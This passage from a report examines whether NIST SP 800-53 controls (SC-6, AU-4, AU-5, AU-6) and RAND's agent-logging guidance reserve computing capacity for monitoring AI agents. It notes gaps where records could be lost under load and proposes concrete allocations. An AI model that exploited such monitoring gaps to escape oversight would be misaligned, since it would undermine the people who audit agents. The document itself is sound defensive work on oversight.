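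Control SC-6 comes closest to reserving capacity. It requires an organisation to protect the availability of chosen resources by allocating them by priority, quota or another method. But CSF Tools' reference page *SC-6* lists the control in none of the baselines, whereas STIGViewer's *NIST 800-53 Rev 5* lists AU-5 in all three. An organisation can therefore meet AU-5 without reserving processor time for its collector. The list of changes in NIST's August 2025 update to the catalogue includes neither control, and NIST's *Public Comments on SP 800-53 Controls* confirms that the baselines stayed the same.

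Some controls in the catalogue do reserve capacity for oversight. AU-4 requires an organisation to allocate enough storage for the logs it has to keep. An optional addition to AU-6, the control on reviewing logs, requires a physically separate system, or part of one, for analysing the full text of administrators' commands. NIST intends this to protect the records from people with extensive rights on the original system, but the separation would also keep agents from competing with the analysis for capacity. The main part of AU-6 requires reviews at a frequency the organisation chooses, but doesn't require it to set aside computing capacity or staff time for them.

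Guidance written for AI agents can have the same gap. RAND's *Recording Agent and Model Activity, Tool Invocation, and Prompt Chains* recommends monitoring agents to detect misuse and lists commercial products for this, but does not mention the capacity that monitoring needs. A company could follow the guidance in full, install one of those products on the agents' own machines, and still lose its records the first time those machines are busy.

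Oversight should not always come first, however. Aerospace Corporation's spacecraft guidance, *AU-5(1)*, suggests several responses when log storage fills up, such as switching to spare storage or recording fewer non-essential events, but it advises engineers to ensure that these responses do not compete with the functions that keep the spacecraft safe. An agent that controls a factory's cooling system would need a similar exception.

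For most other agents, an operator can state the missing guarantee by filling in the blanks in NIST's controls. Under AU-5, the operator could set an alert to reach the oversight team within 60 seconds if more than one record in 1,000 is missing. Under SC-6, the operator could allocate oversight a fifth of the model server, one processor core on each agent's machine and 200 calls a minute to the company database. An auditor could then compare these figures with the results of the latest load test.
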